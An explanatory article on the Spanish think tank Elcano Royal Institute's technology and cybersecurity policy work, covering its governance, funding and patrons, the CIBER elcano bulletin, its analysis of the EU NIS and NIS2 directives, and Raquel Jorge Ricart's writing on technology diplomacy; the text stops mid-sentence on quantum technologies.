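# The Elcano Royal Institute's work on technology and cyber policy

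## What is the Elcano Royal Institute, and how is its technology and cyber work organised?

The Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano, or Elcano) is a Spanish think tank for international and strategic studies. It is based in Madrid and has had an office in Brussels since 2016. It is named after Juan Sebastián de Elcano, the navigator who completed the first voyage round the world in the sixteenth century. Elcano is legally a private, non-profit foundation, but the Spanish state helped to set it up. Its transparency manual (Real Instituto Elcano, 2021) lists the 2001 founders as four ministries (foreign affairs, defence, education and culture, and economy) and nine companies and other bodies, including the telecoms operator Telefónica and the defence and technology company Indra.

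Elcano studies world affairs from a Spanish and European point of view, and writes for politicians, officials, company managers, academics and the press. Its more than fifty researchers cover subjects from jihadist terrorism to water policy. Most of their work appears as short commentaries or as ARIs (from *Análisis del Real Instituto*), the institute's standard analysis papers, which are shorter than its policy papers. The publications are free to read on the institute's website.

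### Governance

A board of trustees, the Patronato, governs the institute, with King Felipe VI as its honorary president. The board meets at least twice a year, approves the annual Action Plan, the budget and the accounts, and appoints the president and the director. Four ministries hold seats by right, as does every organisation that commits to a financial contribution on terms the board sets. An Executive Committee meets six times a year between board meetings. It includes all the companies and ministries on the board, and a trustee proposed by the main opposition party.

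Real Instituto Elcano's annual report, *Memoria 2025* (2026), lists the board's members as of 1 June 2026. They include four former prime ministers (Felipe González, José María Aznar, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and Mariano Rajoy), the serving ministers of foreign affairs, defence, culture and economy, the mayor of Madrid and the governor of the Bank of Spain. Most of the other members are chairs or chief executives of large companies. José Juan Ruiz is the president and María Dolores de Cospedal, a former defence minister, is the vice-president. Charles Powell runs the institute as director.

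### Where technology and cyber policy sit

Since 2022 Elcano has organised its research into ten thematic lines: the future of Europe; peace and security; climate and energy; technology and economic change; Latin America; the United States, China and the world order; Spain's neighbourhood; democracy and citizenship; Spain's influence and image; and globalisation, development and governance. Five themes cut across these lines: cities, culture, gender, migration and global health. Elcano also runs working groups, which are standing private forums where researchers meet officials, companies and outside experts. In 2025 it had 18 groups, which held 68 sessions in total.

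Elcano has no separate line for technology and cyber policy. The *Memoria 2025* places cybersecurity under peace and security, alongside NATO, the defence industry and hybrid threats. The main item for the year was NIS2, the EU's second directive on the security of network and information systems, which member states must write into national law. Elcano and the Interior Ministry's cybersecurity coordination office coordinated the monitoring of that process for Spain's National Cybersecurity Forum. Elcano's working group on cyberpolitics (*ciberpolíticas*, the institute's word for public policy on cybersecurity and conflict in cyberspace) spent the year reviewing how Spain governs cybersecurity.

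Technology policy comes under the line on technology and economic change, which also covers tariffs, financial markets and the price of gold. Its 2025 work dealt with European competitiveness in digital industries, the financing of the EU's artificial intelligence plans, quantum technologies and technology diplomacy. The line has a working group on technological transformations. Another working group covers disinformation, and the related research project, the Iberian Digital Media Observatory, belongs to the line on democracy and citizenship.

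The research lines overlap in practice. Researchers on the technology line also examined undersea cables and the security of open-source software, which could equally count as cybersecurity topics.

Elcano's strategic framework for 2019–2021, which Real Instituto Elcano reprinted in the transparency manual, treated technology and cyberpolitics as separate strands. Cyberpolitics was already a priority, and the aim was to make Elcano a hub for public and private bodies by 2020 and the reference institution in Spain by 2021. Digitalisation was a newer subject, which the institute wanted to include in all its research from 2019. It also opened a separate line on the digital economy and its governance, with support from a different working group. The two strands have remained separate since the present lines began in 2022, and the contents list of Real Instituto Elcano's *Memoria Elcano 2024*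 (2025) has one chapter for security and another for technology. It is unclear whether a joint programme existed before 2019.

Early in 2025 the institute advertised for a single researcher to cover technology, digital and cybersecurity policy together, with a geopolitical focus. The duties listed in Real Instituto Elcano's *Oferta de empleo* (2025) included leading publications, organising working groups and attending meetings with the institute's patrons and funders.

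Elcano has since renamed its line on technology. In the Action Plan for 2025 it was still technology and economic transformations, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Cuerpo y Urtasun asisten a la reunión anual del Patronato* (2024). In the plan for 2026 it became "technology and geoeconomics", The Diplomat in Spain reported. The new name fits the attention Elcano now gives to trade conflict and dependence on foreign suppliers.

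### The researchers

A few people have produced much of the Elcano Royal Institute's work on technology and cyber policy, and their roles change. The first three entries below follow the institute's online biographies, *Félix Arteaga*, *Raquel Jorge Ricart* and *Darío García de Viedma*. The source for Judith Arnal's role is the *Memoria 2025*, and the source for her field is a 2023 article she wrote with Jorge Ricart and Emilio García García, listed on the institute's website. The institute's topic page *Digitalisation* lists Andrés Ortega as a blog author.

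| Name | Role | Field | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Félix Arteaga | Senior Fellow | Defence, security, cybersecurity, disinformation | July 2026 |
| Raquel Jorge Ricart | Non-resident Fellow | Technology and the digital agenda | August 2026 |
| Darío García de Viedma | Fellow | Technology and digital policy, AI and internet governance | August 2026 |
| Judith Arnal | Principal researcher (*investigadora principal*) | Semiconductor policy | Role 2025, article November 2023 |
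| Emilio García García | Contributor | Semiconductor policy | November 2023 |
| Andrés Ortega | Contributor | Digitalisation | March 2021 |

Arteaga covers cybersecurity and disinformation, which fall under two different thematic lines. Jorge Ricart's post is on the technology side, but her biography also lists cybersecurity policy among her areas of expertise.

### Money

Elcano began in 2001 with a budget of about €3 million. Its income reached €4.6 million in 2021 and €5.7 million in 2024, then fell to just under €5.65 million in 2025. The *Memoria 2025* breaks down the 2025 figure by source.

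| Income in 2025 | Euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate patrons | 3,896,614 | 69% |
| Institutional patrons | 754,351 | 13% |
| Projects | 498,392 | 9% |
| Protector partners | 262,501 | 5% |
| Collaborating partners | 234,376 | 4% |

By the institute's own count, 77% of the money was private and 23% public. The headings in Real Instituto Elcano's *Financiación Elcano 2022 2023 2024* (2024) do not separate the two cleanly, since Madrid's city council and the state railway Renfe both appear among the corporate patrons. The Foreign Ministry has also lent Elcano its Madrid headquarters rent-free since 2004, in four-year terms.

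Companies join through the Corporate Partners Programme, which has three tiers and had 46 members in 2025. Corporate patrons sit on the board and, in the 2022–2024 funding lists, paid between €150,000 and €250,000. Protector partners paid between €25,000 and €50,000. Collaborating partners, in the lowest tier, support particular lines of research. In 2025, partners could attend meetings, working groups and online briefings that Elcano held only for them, and they saw its yearly outlook on Spain in the world before the public did.

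Technology firms are present at every level. In June 2026 the board included Telefónica, Indra, IBM, Amazon and Grupo Oesía, a Spanish technology and defence group. Amazon had moved up from protector partner, the level at which both it and Google were listed in 2023 and 2024. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Collaborating Partners* web page from June 2026 lists Apple, Netflix and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Besides money, IBM contributed a data-analysis tool that Elcano used for part of the 2025 edition of its Global Presence Index, which measures the economic, military and "soft" projection of 150 countries.

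In December 2025 the institute's board approved a Strategic Plan for 2026–2030 with four parts: analytical quality and global impact, talent, emerging technologies (including the use of AI in Elcano's own work) and governance. The plan provides for ten new research programmes, a stronger Brussels office and an office in Washington. To pay for this, Elcano aims for an annual budget of €7.5–8 million by 2030, at least a third more than its 2025 income. Its deficit widened from €146,641 in 2024 to €275,938 in 2025. Ruiz argues that the institute has fewer resources than comparable European centres and will lose relevance and independence if it does not close the gap.

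### Can the funders colour the analysis?

Many of Elcano's funders have a stake in the subjects it writes about. The ministries among them make the foreign and defence policy that its researchers assess. The technology companies on its board do business in fields regulated by NIS2 or the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk and for providers of general-purpose models.

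A patron could influence Elcano's work without censoring a paper, because trustees approve the plan that sets which subjects get attention. In its 2019–2021 framework, Elcano promised to respond to the board's growing demands on cyberpolitics. Well-informed board members may simply have seen a real problem early, but the companies and ministries on the board still helped put the subject on the agenda.

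Elcano wrote its 2025 policy paper on quantum technologies with Tecnalia, a research foundation that appears among the corporate patrons in the 2022–2024 funding lists. That year, Google's global head of public affairs, Marcus Jadotte, met Elcano's corporate partners to discuss cloud infrastructure and AI adoption as sources of European growth. Elcano also belongs to the European Cyber Agora, a forum on cybersecurity policy that Microsoft launched with other organisations, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Think tank networks*. These ties are all public, so readers can take them into account.

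A Scientific Council of academics, diplomats and other specialists advises the researchers and, under the 2021 manual, periodically evaluates their publications. This outside review does not fully remove the difficulty on the government side, because the council's members in June 2026 included the economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, who also sits on the board, and the secretary of state for foreign affairs, Diego Martínez Belío.

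Elcano's case for its independence rests partly on having many funders, and its Strategic Plan commits it to raise more money without depending too heavily on any one of them. Even a corporate patron paying €250,000 would have supplied only about 5% of annual income. Elcano also relies on political balance. The former prime ministers on its board come from both of Spain's main parties, and the opposition has a nominee. EuroMeSCo's *Elcano Royal Institute*, a profile by a network of Euro-Mediterranean research institutes, reports that Elcano regards itself as "non-partisan – but not neutral". Its statutes commit it to positions including support for multilateralism, the rule of law and the social market economy.

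A 2015 code requires Elcano's trustees to declare conflicts of interest and stay out of the decisions affected, and staff to report their own conflicts in writing. Transparify, which rates think tanks on how openly they disclose their funding, gave Elcano four stars in 2018.

These safeguards protect better against a single dominant sponsor or party than against many patrons who want the same thing, such as lighter digital regulation or more public spending on defence technology. An abstention rule works better for a vote on a contract than for a discussion of next year's research themes, in which nearly every trustee has some interest. This doesn't prove that a patron has ever changed a paper, but it suggests that influence is more likely to appear in the choice of subjects than in the wording of any one text.

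### Output and influence

Elcano counted 326 publications in 2025 across all its research lines. Just over half were ARIs, 39% were commentaries and 5.5% were policy papers. About three quarters were in Spanish and the rest in English. The institute ran 19 research projects and held 193 meetings and events. Only 36 of the meetings and events were open to the public, which means that much of its contact with officials and companies leaves no public record.

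The institute's website had nearly 1.5 million visits, 20% more than in 2024, and media mentions rose by 37.5% to a record of almost 7,500. Researchers gave more than 1,000 interviews.

Ruiz warns against making too much of such totals. In his letter opening the *Memoria 2025*, he writes that think tanks must not confuse activity with influence or quantity with quality, and he complains that European think tanks do not measure their combined impact. He also cites experimental research in which a policy recommendation's chance of adoption rose by more than 65% relative to a control group when the sender shared the recipient's ideology. Recommendations from the opposite side had no detectable effect. If that holds for Spain, a reputation for favouring one party would leave Elcano with little influence over the other, however good its papers were.

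## What has the institute done on cybersecurity policy?

Elcano's cybersecurity research mostly covers which public bodies should be in charge, what the law should require of companies, and how Spain should apply EU rules. From 2015 its main outlet for this work was the bulletin CIBER elcano, and Félix Arteaga has been its most regular author on the subject. The institute has also worked directly with the Spanish authorities, most recently on NIS2.

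### The CIBER elcano bulletin

In March 2015, Elcano launched CIBER elcano, a monthly report for decision-makers in government, business and universities, with Thiber, a Spanish cybersecurity think tank founded two years earlier. Enrique Fojón Chamorro, then Thiber's deputy director, co-wrote the commentary announcing it, *En favor de una política nacional de ciberseguridad en España* (Arteaga and Fojón Chamorro, 2015). Spanish readers could already follow cybersecurity through trade magazines and the websites of two public bodies, the National Cybersecurity Institute and the National Cryptologic Centre. The new report gave priority to governance, management and policy.

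Thiber prepared the bulletin, according to a press article in a 2018 collection hosted by the security company ESET. It is unclear who edited it. The bulletin reached number 64 in March 2021, averaging ten to eleven issues a year, and skipped August 2020.

A typical issue had two or three articles, in Spanish or English, followed by links to documents, videos and events. The October 2020 issue, summarised on Elcano's archive page *(Sin) Mujeres, Paz y Seguridad*, opened with Arteaga on the EU's search for digital sovereignty. Javier Alonso Lecuit, another Elcano researcher, wrote about privacy and lawful interception in 5G networks. Danny Steed discussed what a British report on Russian interference meant for the UK's next cybersecurity strategy.

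The topic page Real Instituto Elcano's *Ciberseguridad* gives the main subjects of eight issues.

| Issue | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | July 2020 | Cyber lessons from COVID-19; synthetic media as a weapon |
| 58 | September 2020 | Disinformation; economics of cybersecurity; Latin America |
| 59 | October 2020 | EU digital sovereignty; 5G; the UK's Russia report |
| 60 | November 2020 | Digitalisation; AI; cybersecurity policy |
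| 61 | December 2020 | Semiconductors; 5G; AI |
| 62 | January 2021 | Cybersecurity in the EU; hacking back |
| 63 | February 2021 | The NIS2 proposal; the UK's National Cyber Force |
| 64 | March 2021 | The first NIS directive in Spain; cyber due diligence |

It is unclear whether issue 64 was the last or another bulletin replaced it. On a 2025 version of the topic page, the institute's newest entries were all individual articles, on subjects such as cyber resilience and the technology used in Ukraine and Gaza.

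The bulletin had some readers in the armed forces. In March 2018, a newsletter from Spain's defence staff (EMAD, 2018) recommended it in a short list of links, next to a cybersecurity digest from Telefónica.

### An example: issue 64

On 2 March 2021, Elcano published two ARIs on the same two subjects as issue 64. The longer-running debate was about the first NIS directive, which the EU adopted in 2016. It required operators of essential services, such as banks, energy suppliers and hospitals, to secure their networks and report serious incidents. It also covered some digital providers, including online marketplaces, cloud services and search engines. Spain wrote it into national law through a decree-law in September 2018, according to the official gazette (BOE, 2021), and added detailed rules in January 2021.

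In *Dos años de vigencia de la trasposición de la directiva NIS* (2021), Vicente Moret Millás reviewed how the transposition of the NIS directive had worked after two years. He was a lawyer for the Spanish parliament and also worked with the law firm Andersen Tax & Legal. He wrote for the people preparing NIS2 and the companies that would have to comply with it. His overall verdict was clearly positive because Europe at last had a common legal basis for network security, but he also set out nine problems.

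Many companies could not tell whether the law applied to them. Operators that the authorities had designated as critical knew that it did, but a company could also provide an essential service without being designated, and then it had to decide for itself whether it was covered. Companies that were covered often struggled to find out what the law required. The 2018 text had no clear list of duties and no thresholds for reporting an incident, and it divided supervision among so many authorities that some firms did not know which one supervised them. The rules of January 2021 dealt with the duties and the thresholds, but they came more than two years late.

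In the meantime, companies saw little inspection and few penalties, and many relaxed. Moret Millás contrasts this with data protection, where companies took the rules seriously because an authority could impose strong sanctions. Some firms believed that following data protection law was enough to make them secure. He objects that they were ignoring attacks that threaten their ability to keep operating.

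He wanted EU lawmakers to learn from these failures when writing NIS2. He also thought that the most important digital providers should have the same duties as banks or power companies, as the draft directive already proposed. His evidence was thin, as he admits. The Spanish authorities had published no full evaluation of the law, so he relied on consultants' surveys and on what companies and officials had told him. This evidence was enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they were.

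The issue's other subject was international law. Cocchini (2021), in *Ciberdiligencia debida*, asked whether the law of cyberspace needs an updated duty of due diligence. In general international law, this is a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Cocchini started from the premise that states have not agreed on binding international rules for cyberspace.

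### Félix Arteaga: from defence to cybersecurity

Arteaga came to cybersecurity from the armed forces and defence studies. According to his Elcano biography, he is a retired officer with a doctorate in international relations and ran a European Commission programme on security-sector reform in Paraguay in 1999–2000. He published a book on Europe's security and defence identity in 1999 and a policy paper on restructuring Spanish defence in 2013.

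He has continued to work in that field. Real Instituto Elcano's *Memoria 2016* (2017) lists his papers on European defence and on Spain's role in Afghanistan, both from the year after the bulletin began. In 2025 he co-wrote a policy paper on whether Spain could benefit from the revival of European defence. His background shows in his approach to cybersecurity, which he treats as a state responsibility that needs leadership, staff and a budget.

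#### Who should be in charge

In the 2015 commentary, Arteaga and Fojón Chamorro also proposed a way to govern cybersecurity in Spain. They thought the country had completed the first stage. It had a strategy, several incident response teams, a military cyber command and a national Cybersecurity Council. Early that year the government had also stopped rotating the council's leadership among ministries and agencies and given it to the National Intelligence Centre (CNI).

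The authors preferred this to rotation because a single leader made it easier to govern and develop the new function, but they saw it as temporary. If cybersecurity grew as expected, it would have to leave the intelligence "incubator" and become independent of the existing security services. It would also need its own money, since building it would carry a cost that other ministries' limited budgets could not cover. They expected trained people and technology to be even harder to find than funds.

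The shortage of specialists is also a reason to be cautious about the plan, because a separate body would compete for them with the intelligence service, the army and the police, at least at first. The commentary does not say when the benefits of independence would outweigh this drawback, or what kind of body should take over from the CNI.

Having a single leader also did not make things simple for companies. Six years later, Moret Millás found that the number of authorities involved still confused firms. The 2015 proposal mainly addressed control of the national council, which is a separate problem from supervising individual companies.

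#### Companies as partners

Arteaga and Fojón Chamorro distinguished a "national cybersecurity policy" from a "policy of national cybersecurity". The policy they proposed is national because it involves the whole country. They wanted industry, technology firms and universities to help manage cybersecurity, and social and political bodies to help oversee it. Spain already had a National Forum for Digital Trust that studied ways to promote information technology, but the two considered its membership and role too narrow.

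They also argued that a policy concerned only with threats would miss an economic opportunity. The world cybersecurity market was worth $68 billion in 2013, and they cited a forecast of $120 billion for 2020. They recommended using public purchasing, research priorities, investment incentives and centres of excellence so that Spain would produce cybersecurity as well as buy it.

The two aims can conflict, because a company that sells security products has a commercial interest in the rules and contracts it helps to shape. The commentary's only proposed safeguard is wider oversight. A later Elcano paper comes closer to addressing this conflict. According to its summary on the institute's archive page *La digitalización, en el ojo del huracán geopolítico*, cybersecurity policy should include the state, business and society, but also make clear how it weighs their different goals and what the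 state's own role is.

#### Europe's capacity

In February 2021, just after the European Commission proposed NIS2, Arteaga (2021) explained in *La evaluación y la revisión de la Directiva NIS* why the first directive had fallen short. Each country had identified essential operators in its own way and set its own duties and penalties, so a company working in several countries had to follow several procedures. Governments also differed widely in funding and staff, and shared little information. As a result, the EU had not noticeably improved its shared understanding of threats or its ability to manage a crisis together.

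The survey data Arteaga used were more favourable. In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 82% of organisations said that the directive had improved security. About 48% of the Spanish respondents had implemented it, against an average of 58.6%. Their most common difficulties were the priority they gave to other rules such as data protection law (51.2%), a lack of clarity (32.6%) and limited support from the national authorities (27.9%). These answers support several of Moret Millás's complaints, but only 50 Spanish organisations took part, and Arteaga warns against generalising from their answers.

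The NIS2 proposal covered more sectors, including public administration, space, food and postal services. It replaced the old division between essential operators and digital providers with one between "essential" and "important" entities. Authorities would inspect essential entities in advance, but important ones only on clear evidence of a breach. Managers would carry more responsibility for security, and governments would review one another's policies.

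Arteaga reported that public authorities would need 20–30% more resources to supervise the new system. Large organisations would need to increase their efforts by 22% if they were new to the rules and by 10% if they were already covered. The Commission expected the package to reduce the cost of incidents by about €11.3 billion.

Arteaga saw it as a weakness that the Commission had again chosen a directive instead of a regulation, which would have applied directly and produced more uniform rules. The European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for a regulation for this reason. The main complaint against the first directive, that it led to uneven national laws, supports that view.

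His own recommendation was that the Spanish government evaluate its first transposition, as the Commission had evaluated the directive, while it studied the new proposal. Moret Millás's review, published three weeks later, was an informal attempt at such an evaluation, without official data.

### Javier Alonso Lecuit and the private sector

Alonso Lecuit has concentrated on how EU digital rules affect companies and networks. He wrote for Elcano about the EU's data protection regulation in 2018 and about 5G in 2020. *Directiva NIS2* (Alonso Lecuit, 2021), a working paper published in April 2021, describes how the private sector saw the proposed new directive and reviews the first directive, its transposition and its evaluation. Elcano published this paper and the studies of the NIS rules by Arteaga and Moret Millás in under three months, while the EU was still negotiating the new text.

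Industry's views were already partly public, because associations had answered the Commission's consultation. Arteaga had summarised several of the replies:

- GSMA, which represents mobile operators, wanted simpler procedures and wanted the directive to cover suppliers of hardware and software.
- ETNO, the association of European telecoms networks, wanted the whole supply chain included and an end to overlaps with other EU rules.
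- The European Banking Federation complained that some countries made excessive demands on certain banking services.
- The European Cyber Security Organisation wanted even the smallest suppliers included and more sharing of information between companies and governments.

Almost all of them wanted more uniform rules, but they agreed less on how widely the rules should apply. The Commission left most small firms out, though Arteaga pointed out that the rules would still affect these firms indirectly.

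In November 2022 the Spanish parliament's science and technology office, Oficina C (2022), listed Elcano researcher Alonso Lecuit as a member of the National Cybersecurity Forum's committee of independent experts. This was before Elcano's work on NIS2 at the forum in 2025.

### Disinformation

Elcano's cybersecurity researchers have also treated disinformation as a security problem. In issue 58 of the bulletin, Arteaga called for a "change of model" in how governments fight it. According to the institute's summary, Arteaga's central argument was that the fight needs a scientific basis and sound methods, which neither the EU nor Spain had yet developed.

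Elcano also worked on disinformation through IBERIFIER, a research project that began in 2021 with European Commission funding and preceded the present phase of the Iberian Digital Media Observatory. According to Real Instituto Elcano's *Memoria Elcano 2021* (2022), the University of Navarra led the project's 23 Spanish and Portuguese institutions: 12 universities, five fact-checking organisations and news agencies, and six research centres, including Elcano. More than 70 researchers from fields such as digital communication, computing and data science were to study online media and monitor disinformation in both countries. The project was one of eight regional hubs in an EU-wide network.

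In 2023 Arteaga and Ángel Badillo published a report through IBERIFIER on the strategic impact of disinformation in Spain, *El impacto estratégico de la desinformación en España*. In 2026 Arteaga took part in a seminar on how the EU and Japan could use their security and defence partnership to cooperate against disinformation.

### NIS2 and the Cyberpolitics working group

Elcano first commented on the NIS rules and later helped follow their adoption within the National Cybersecurity Forum, which brings public bodies and companies together. The government's Departamento de Seguridad Nacional presents the forum as a "motor" of public-private cooperation in *Foro Nacional de Ciberseguridad* (2023).

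In 2025, Elcano worked with the Interior Ministry on NIS2 while the Cyberpolitics group reviewed cybersecurity governance. The two subjects are closely linked, because a law that applies NIS2 has to specify which authorities supervise whom. The group returned to the question that Arteaga and Fojón Chamorro had raised ten years earlier.

This arrangement gave Elcano access to officials and companies while the rules were still open to change, but no power over the law. Its partner, the Interior Ministry, had a stake in the result because the ministry's powers depend on the governance model. Elcano's *Memoria 2025* contains no conclusions from the working group's review.

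Spain was slow to apply the first directive in full, issuing its detailed rules four and a half years after the EU adopted it. *La normativa y organización española sobre ciberseguridad*, a 2025 legal study for local governments by Varela Hernández, still treated the 2018 decree-law as the core of the Spanish framework and NIS2 as the next stage. It is unclear whether Spain had finished transposing NIS2 by late 2026.

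Also, no public evidence links a specific provision of Spain's NIS2 legislation to an Elcano proposal. Similar wording would not prove influence. For example, Moret Millás wanted to end the division between essential operators and digital providers, but NIS2 requires that change of every member state. The choice of who leads cybersecurity in Spain would be a better test, because the government has more freedom to decide this. A law that moved the role from the CNI to an independent body would match what Arteaga and Fojón Chamorro recommended in 2015, though others may have wanted the same.

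## What has Raquel Jorge Ricart argued about technology and foreign policy?

Raquel Jorge Ricart has argued since 2021 that governments should make technology a field of foreign policy with its own strategy and staff. Technology foreign policy, also called tech diplomacy, means using diplomacy to shape technology rules, standards and partnerships abroad. She has also written about the EU's technology partnerships with the United States and India, how Spain decides which technologies are critical, and quantum technologies.

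### The 2021 proposal

Jorge Ricart was a Fulbright scholar in Washington when Elcano published her ARI, *Hacia una nueva línea de acción exterior tecnológica en España y Europa*, in February 2021. Spain's foreign minister at the time, Arancha González Laya, had described three fractures in the international order: socio-economic, environmental and technological. Jorge Ricart (2021) argued that digital change was moving too fast and spreading too widely for multilateral bodies and most states to anticipate or manage.

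Most governments dealt with technology as part of trade, security or other diplomatic work. Jorge Ricart thought this no longer worked, partly because companies now hold information that diplomats need. A telecoms firm, for example, may be the first to know that a government has blocked the internet on election day. In Brussels, the commissioners for competition and the single market shared responsibility for digital policy, which she linked to slow or inconsistent responses.

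Much of her evidence concerned how Europe depended on others and how China was expanding. The EU made only about 10% of the world's advanced data-processing components, and by 2050 it would need 60 times as much lithium. Huawei had won a $172.5 million smart-city contract in Nairobi. Since 2013, China had put more than $17 billion into its Digital Silk Road, which finances cables, data centres and online commerce abroad.

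These figures show a shortage of factories, raw materials and investment, which more diplomats alone would not fix. Jorge Ricart partly accepts this. She writes that technology foreign policy is more domestic than it seems, and that Spain would be credible abroad only if it first met its own targets. These included extending 5G coverage from 30% to 100% and giving 80% of people basic digital skills.

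She took Denmark and France as models. Denmark appointed a technology ambassador in 2017, with offices in Copenhagen, Beijing and Silicon Valley. The ambassador works with Danish embassies but carries out the role independently, building alliances with industry, attending multilateral forums and bringing governments together with companies and civil society. France has a directorate for cybersecurity and strategic technology affairs inside its foreign ministry.

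Spain had only an ambassador for hybrid threats and cybersecurity, a post it created in 2020. Her proposals for Spain were:

- a long-term policy that would outlast elections, prepared with the government's foresight office, the regions and companies;
- a home for the policy in the State Secretariat for Global Spain, the part of the foreign ministry that dealt with strategy and the country's image;
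- a technology ambassador with a large team and a permanent role, since a special envoy would be too weak;
- separate treatment of science diplomacy, which cannot deal with matters such as military AI or the regulation of large technology companies.

The English version, *Towards a new technology foreign policy line in Spain and the EU*, followed in March 2021 and covered the EU at greater length. In it she called for a special representative for digital affairs in the EU's diplomatic service and in every member state's foreign ministry.

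She is less clear about how the new field would relate to the old ones. In the ARI she objected to treating technology as merely a cross-cutting issue, but in a July 2021 post, *What is at stake for Spain*, she called technology governance "not a thematic issue, but a cross-cutting one". The two statements are compatible if she meant a separate office whose work touches every field. But that work would overlap with the work of officials who already handle trade, defence and development aid. She expected some institutional resistance and recommended consultation, but did not explain who would settle a dispute.

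### What Spain did

The Spanish government was already working on a similar plan. In December 2020, González (2020) reported that the foreign ministry hoped to present a strategy on technology and global order in early 2021. Its four chapters would cover security and geopolitics, the digital economy, rights and democracy, and biotechnology. Manuel Muñiz, the secretary of state for Global Spain, promised that the strategy would transform how Spain conducts diplomacy.

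According to her Elcano Royal Institute biography, Jorge Ricart worked on planning this National Strategy on Technology and Global Order under a technical assistance contract at the State Secretariat for Global Spain, the body her ARI proposed as the policy's home. It is unclear whether the contract began before or after the ARI, so it is hard to tell whether her proposals influenced the ministry or reflected plans she already knew from working there.

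The Diplomat in Spain reported that the strategy later went to the Council of Ministers, which was handling it as a plan for the next four years. José Manuel Albares then replaced González Laya as foreign minister in 2021. Muñiz resigned and the government abolished his state secretariat, according to The Diplomat in Spain. A 2025 organisation chart from the Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores, Unión Europea y Cooperación has no state secretariat of that name. It is unclear whether the government adopted the strategy.

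Jorge Ricart wanted a policy that could survive a change of government, but the office she chose for it disappeared after a change of minister. Muñiz continued to make the case after leaving office, arguing in *Technology diplomacy for the digital era* (2023) that foreign ministries need new instruments, new skills and specific strategies for technology.

### The council with the United States

The EU and the United States set up a Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, after the trade disputes of Donald Trump's first term. It was a practical test of technology diplomacy, with ministerial meetings and ten working groups. Jorge Ricart, by then a policy analyst at Elcano, examined it with José Ignacio Torreblanca, who headed the Madrid office of the European Council on Foreign Relations, in a paper published by the Spanish business school Esade.

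Torreblanca and Jorge-Ricart (2022), in *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC)*, found that the United States and the EU shared goals but had different reasons for pursuing them. Both wanted to limit the power of large technology companies, protect democratic institutions and stop authoritarian states from exploiting digital tools. The United States saw technology as a matter of national security and competition with China, while the EU mainly wanted to reduce its own vulnerabilities. The EU had become a "regulatory superpower" almost by default and lacked the instruments and resources to project technological power abroad.

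The authors divided the council's work into markets, security and democracy. They saw the most promise in security, where the two sides had reached a preliminary understanding on screening foreign investment, coordinating export controls and protecting supply chains, especially for semiconductors. They saw the greatest risks in subjects the council had left out. One was the transfer of personal data across the Atlantic, which they compared to a time bomb under the negotiating table. Another was the regulation of online platforms, where the EU preferred to set rules in advance and the United States to act afterwards.

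The paper's figure of about $15 trillion mobilised by the Digital Silk Road is almost certainly wrong. It was close to China's entire annual output and almost 900 times the sum in Jorge Ricart's ARI a year earlier. The paper's argument about Chinese influence does not depend on the exact amount, but the error greatly exaggerates the scale of the competition.

Other analysts were more guarded about the council's prospects. The Barcelona think tank CIDOB advised caution in *The Trade and Technology Council*, citing the council's first few months of work and the history of transatlantic trade relations. Schneider-Petsinger (2022), in *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, warned that new disputes, such as the one over American subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, could overshadow the council. Torreblanca and Jorge-Ricart had also warned that data privacy and China could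 derail the effort, so they differed from these analysts mostly in emphasis.

The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council held its fourth ministerial meeting in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, according to its *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023). It is unclear whether the council has met since Trump returned to office in 2025.

### The council with India

In February 2023 the EU launched a second trade and technology council, with India. It has three working groups, on digital governance and connectivity, clean energy technologies, and trade and supply chains. Cogo Morales and Jorge Ricart (2023) assessed it that month in an Elcano commentary, *The EU-India Trade and Technology Council*.

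They argued that the new council was created largely because of China. The US had hoped to use the transatlantic council to agree a common position on China, but the EU did not want a forum for that. The EU could work with India to reduce its reliance on China without joining an anti-Chinese bloc. India wanted to depend less on both China and Russia. It had already banned Chinese apps, investigated Chinese manufacturers and promoted itself to companies such as Apple and Samsung as an alternative place to manufacture their products.

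Cogo Morales and Jorge Ricart expected three benefits. Regular meetings would let the two sides combine long-term plans with quick responses to crises. Officials might also align some technical work with the transatlantic council, even if the two forums stayed politically separate. The EU would also gain another Indo-Pacific partner besides Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They saw the main difficulty within Europe, where governments disagreed about China. The Netherlands, for example, was considering whether to join American export controls on semiconductors.

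Jorge Ricart and Torreblanca saw the transatlantic council as a chance to help set the rules of global technology governance. A year later, Jorge Ricart and Cogo Morales described its work so far more modestly, as mostly sharing information, mapping risks and defining best practices.

The council with India first met in May 2023, according to the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. It says technology has since become central to EU-India relations, with talks on semiconductors, 6G, AI, high-performance computing and space. The two sides signed a memorandum on semiconductors in 2023. But Kathuria and Sánchez-Cacicedo, in *Tapping into the momentum*, report that poor coordination within each side, and between governments and companies, has hampered progress. Jorge Ricart had wanted a single technology office to solve a similar problem.

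### Which technologies are critical?

Jorge Ricart has examined how Spain decides which technologies are critical, a decision a government has to make before it can protect them. Her May 2022 paper, *Critical Technologies and Industrial Capabilities*, found a clear definition in only one policy tool, the screening of foreign investment (Jorge-Ricart, 2022). She wrote it for a network of defence-industry specialists that the French institute IRIS coordinates.

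Spain's 2020 industrial policy guidelines did not define the term, and the 2021 National Security Strategy used it once, in a passage on export controls. The strategy's list of strategic goods mixed technologies with items such as medical equipment and chemicals. The board that controls exports of defence goods and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, could legally identify only chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

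The investment rules, by contrast, used an EU list that included AI, robotics, semiconductors, cybersecurity, energy storage, quantum technologies and biotechnology. Spain used these rules actively, and was one of five member states that together accounted for more than 90% of the cases notified under the EU's screening system.

She recommended that Spain map its industrial and technological capabilities, sort them into clear categories and then prioritize some technologies. Setting priorities is the hardest step. The investment list is clear but covers most of advanced industry, so officials can use it to decide which takeovers to examine, but not where to spend limited public money. She did not propose a ranking.

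### Quantum technologies

Jorge Ricart returned to the question of priorities in a 2025 policy paper on quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale. She and Judith Arnal wrote it for Elcano with three specialists from Tecnalia, one of the institute's patrons. Arizaga, Gil and colleagues (2025), in *Tecnologías cuánticas*, distinguish three fields:

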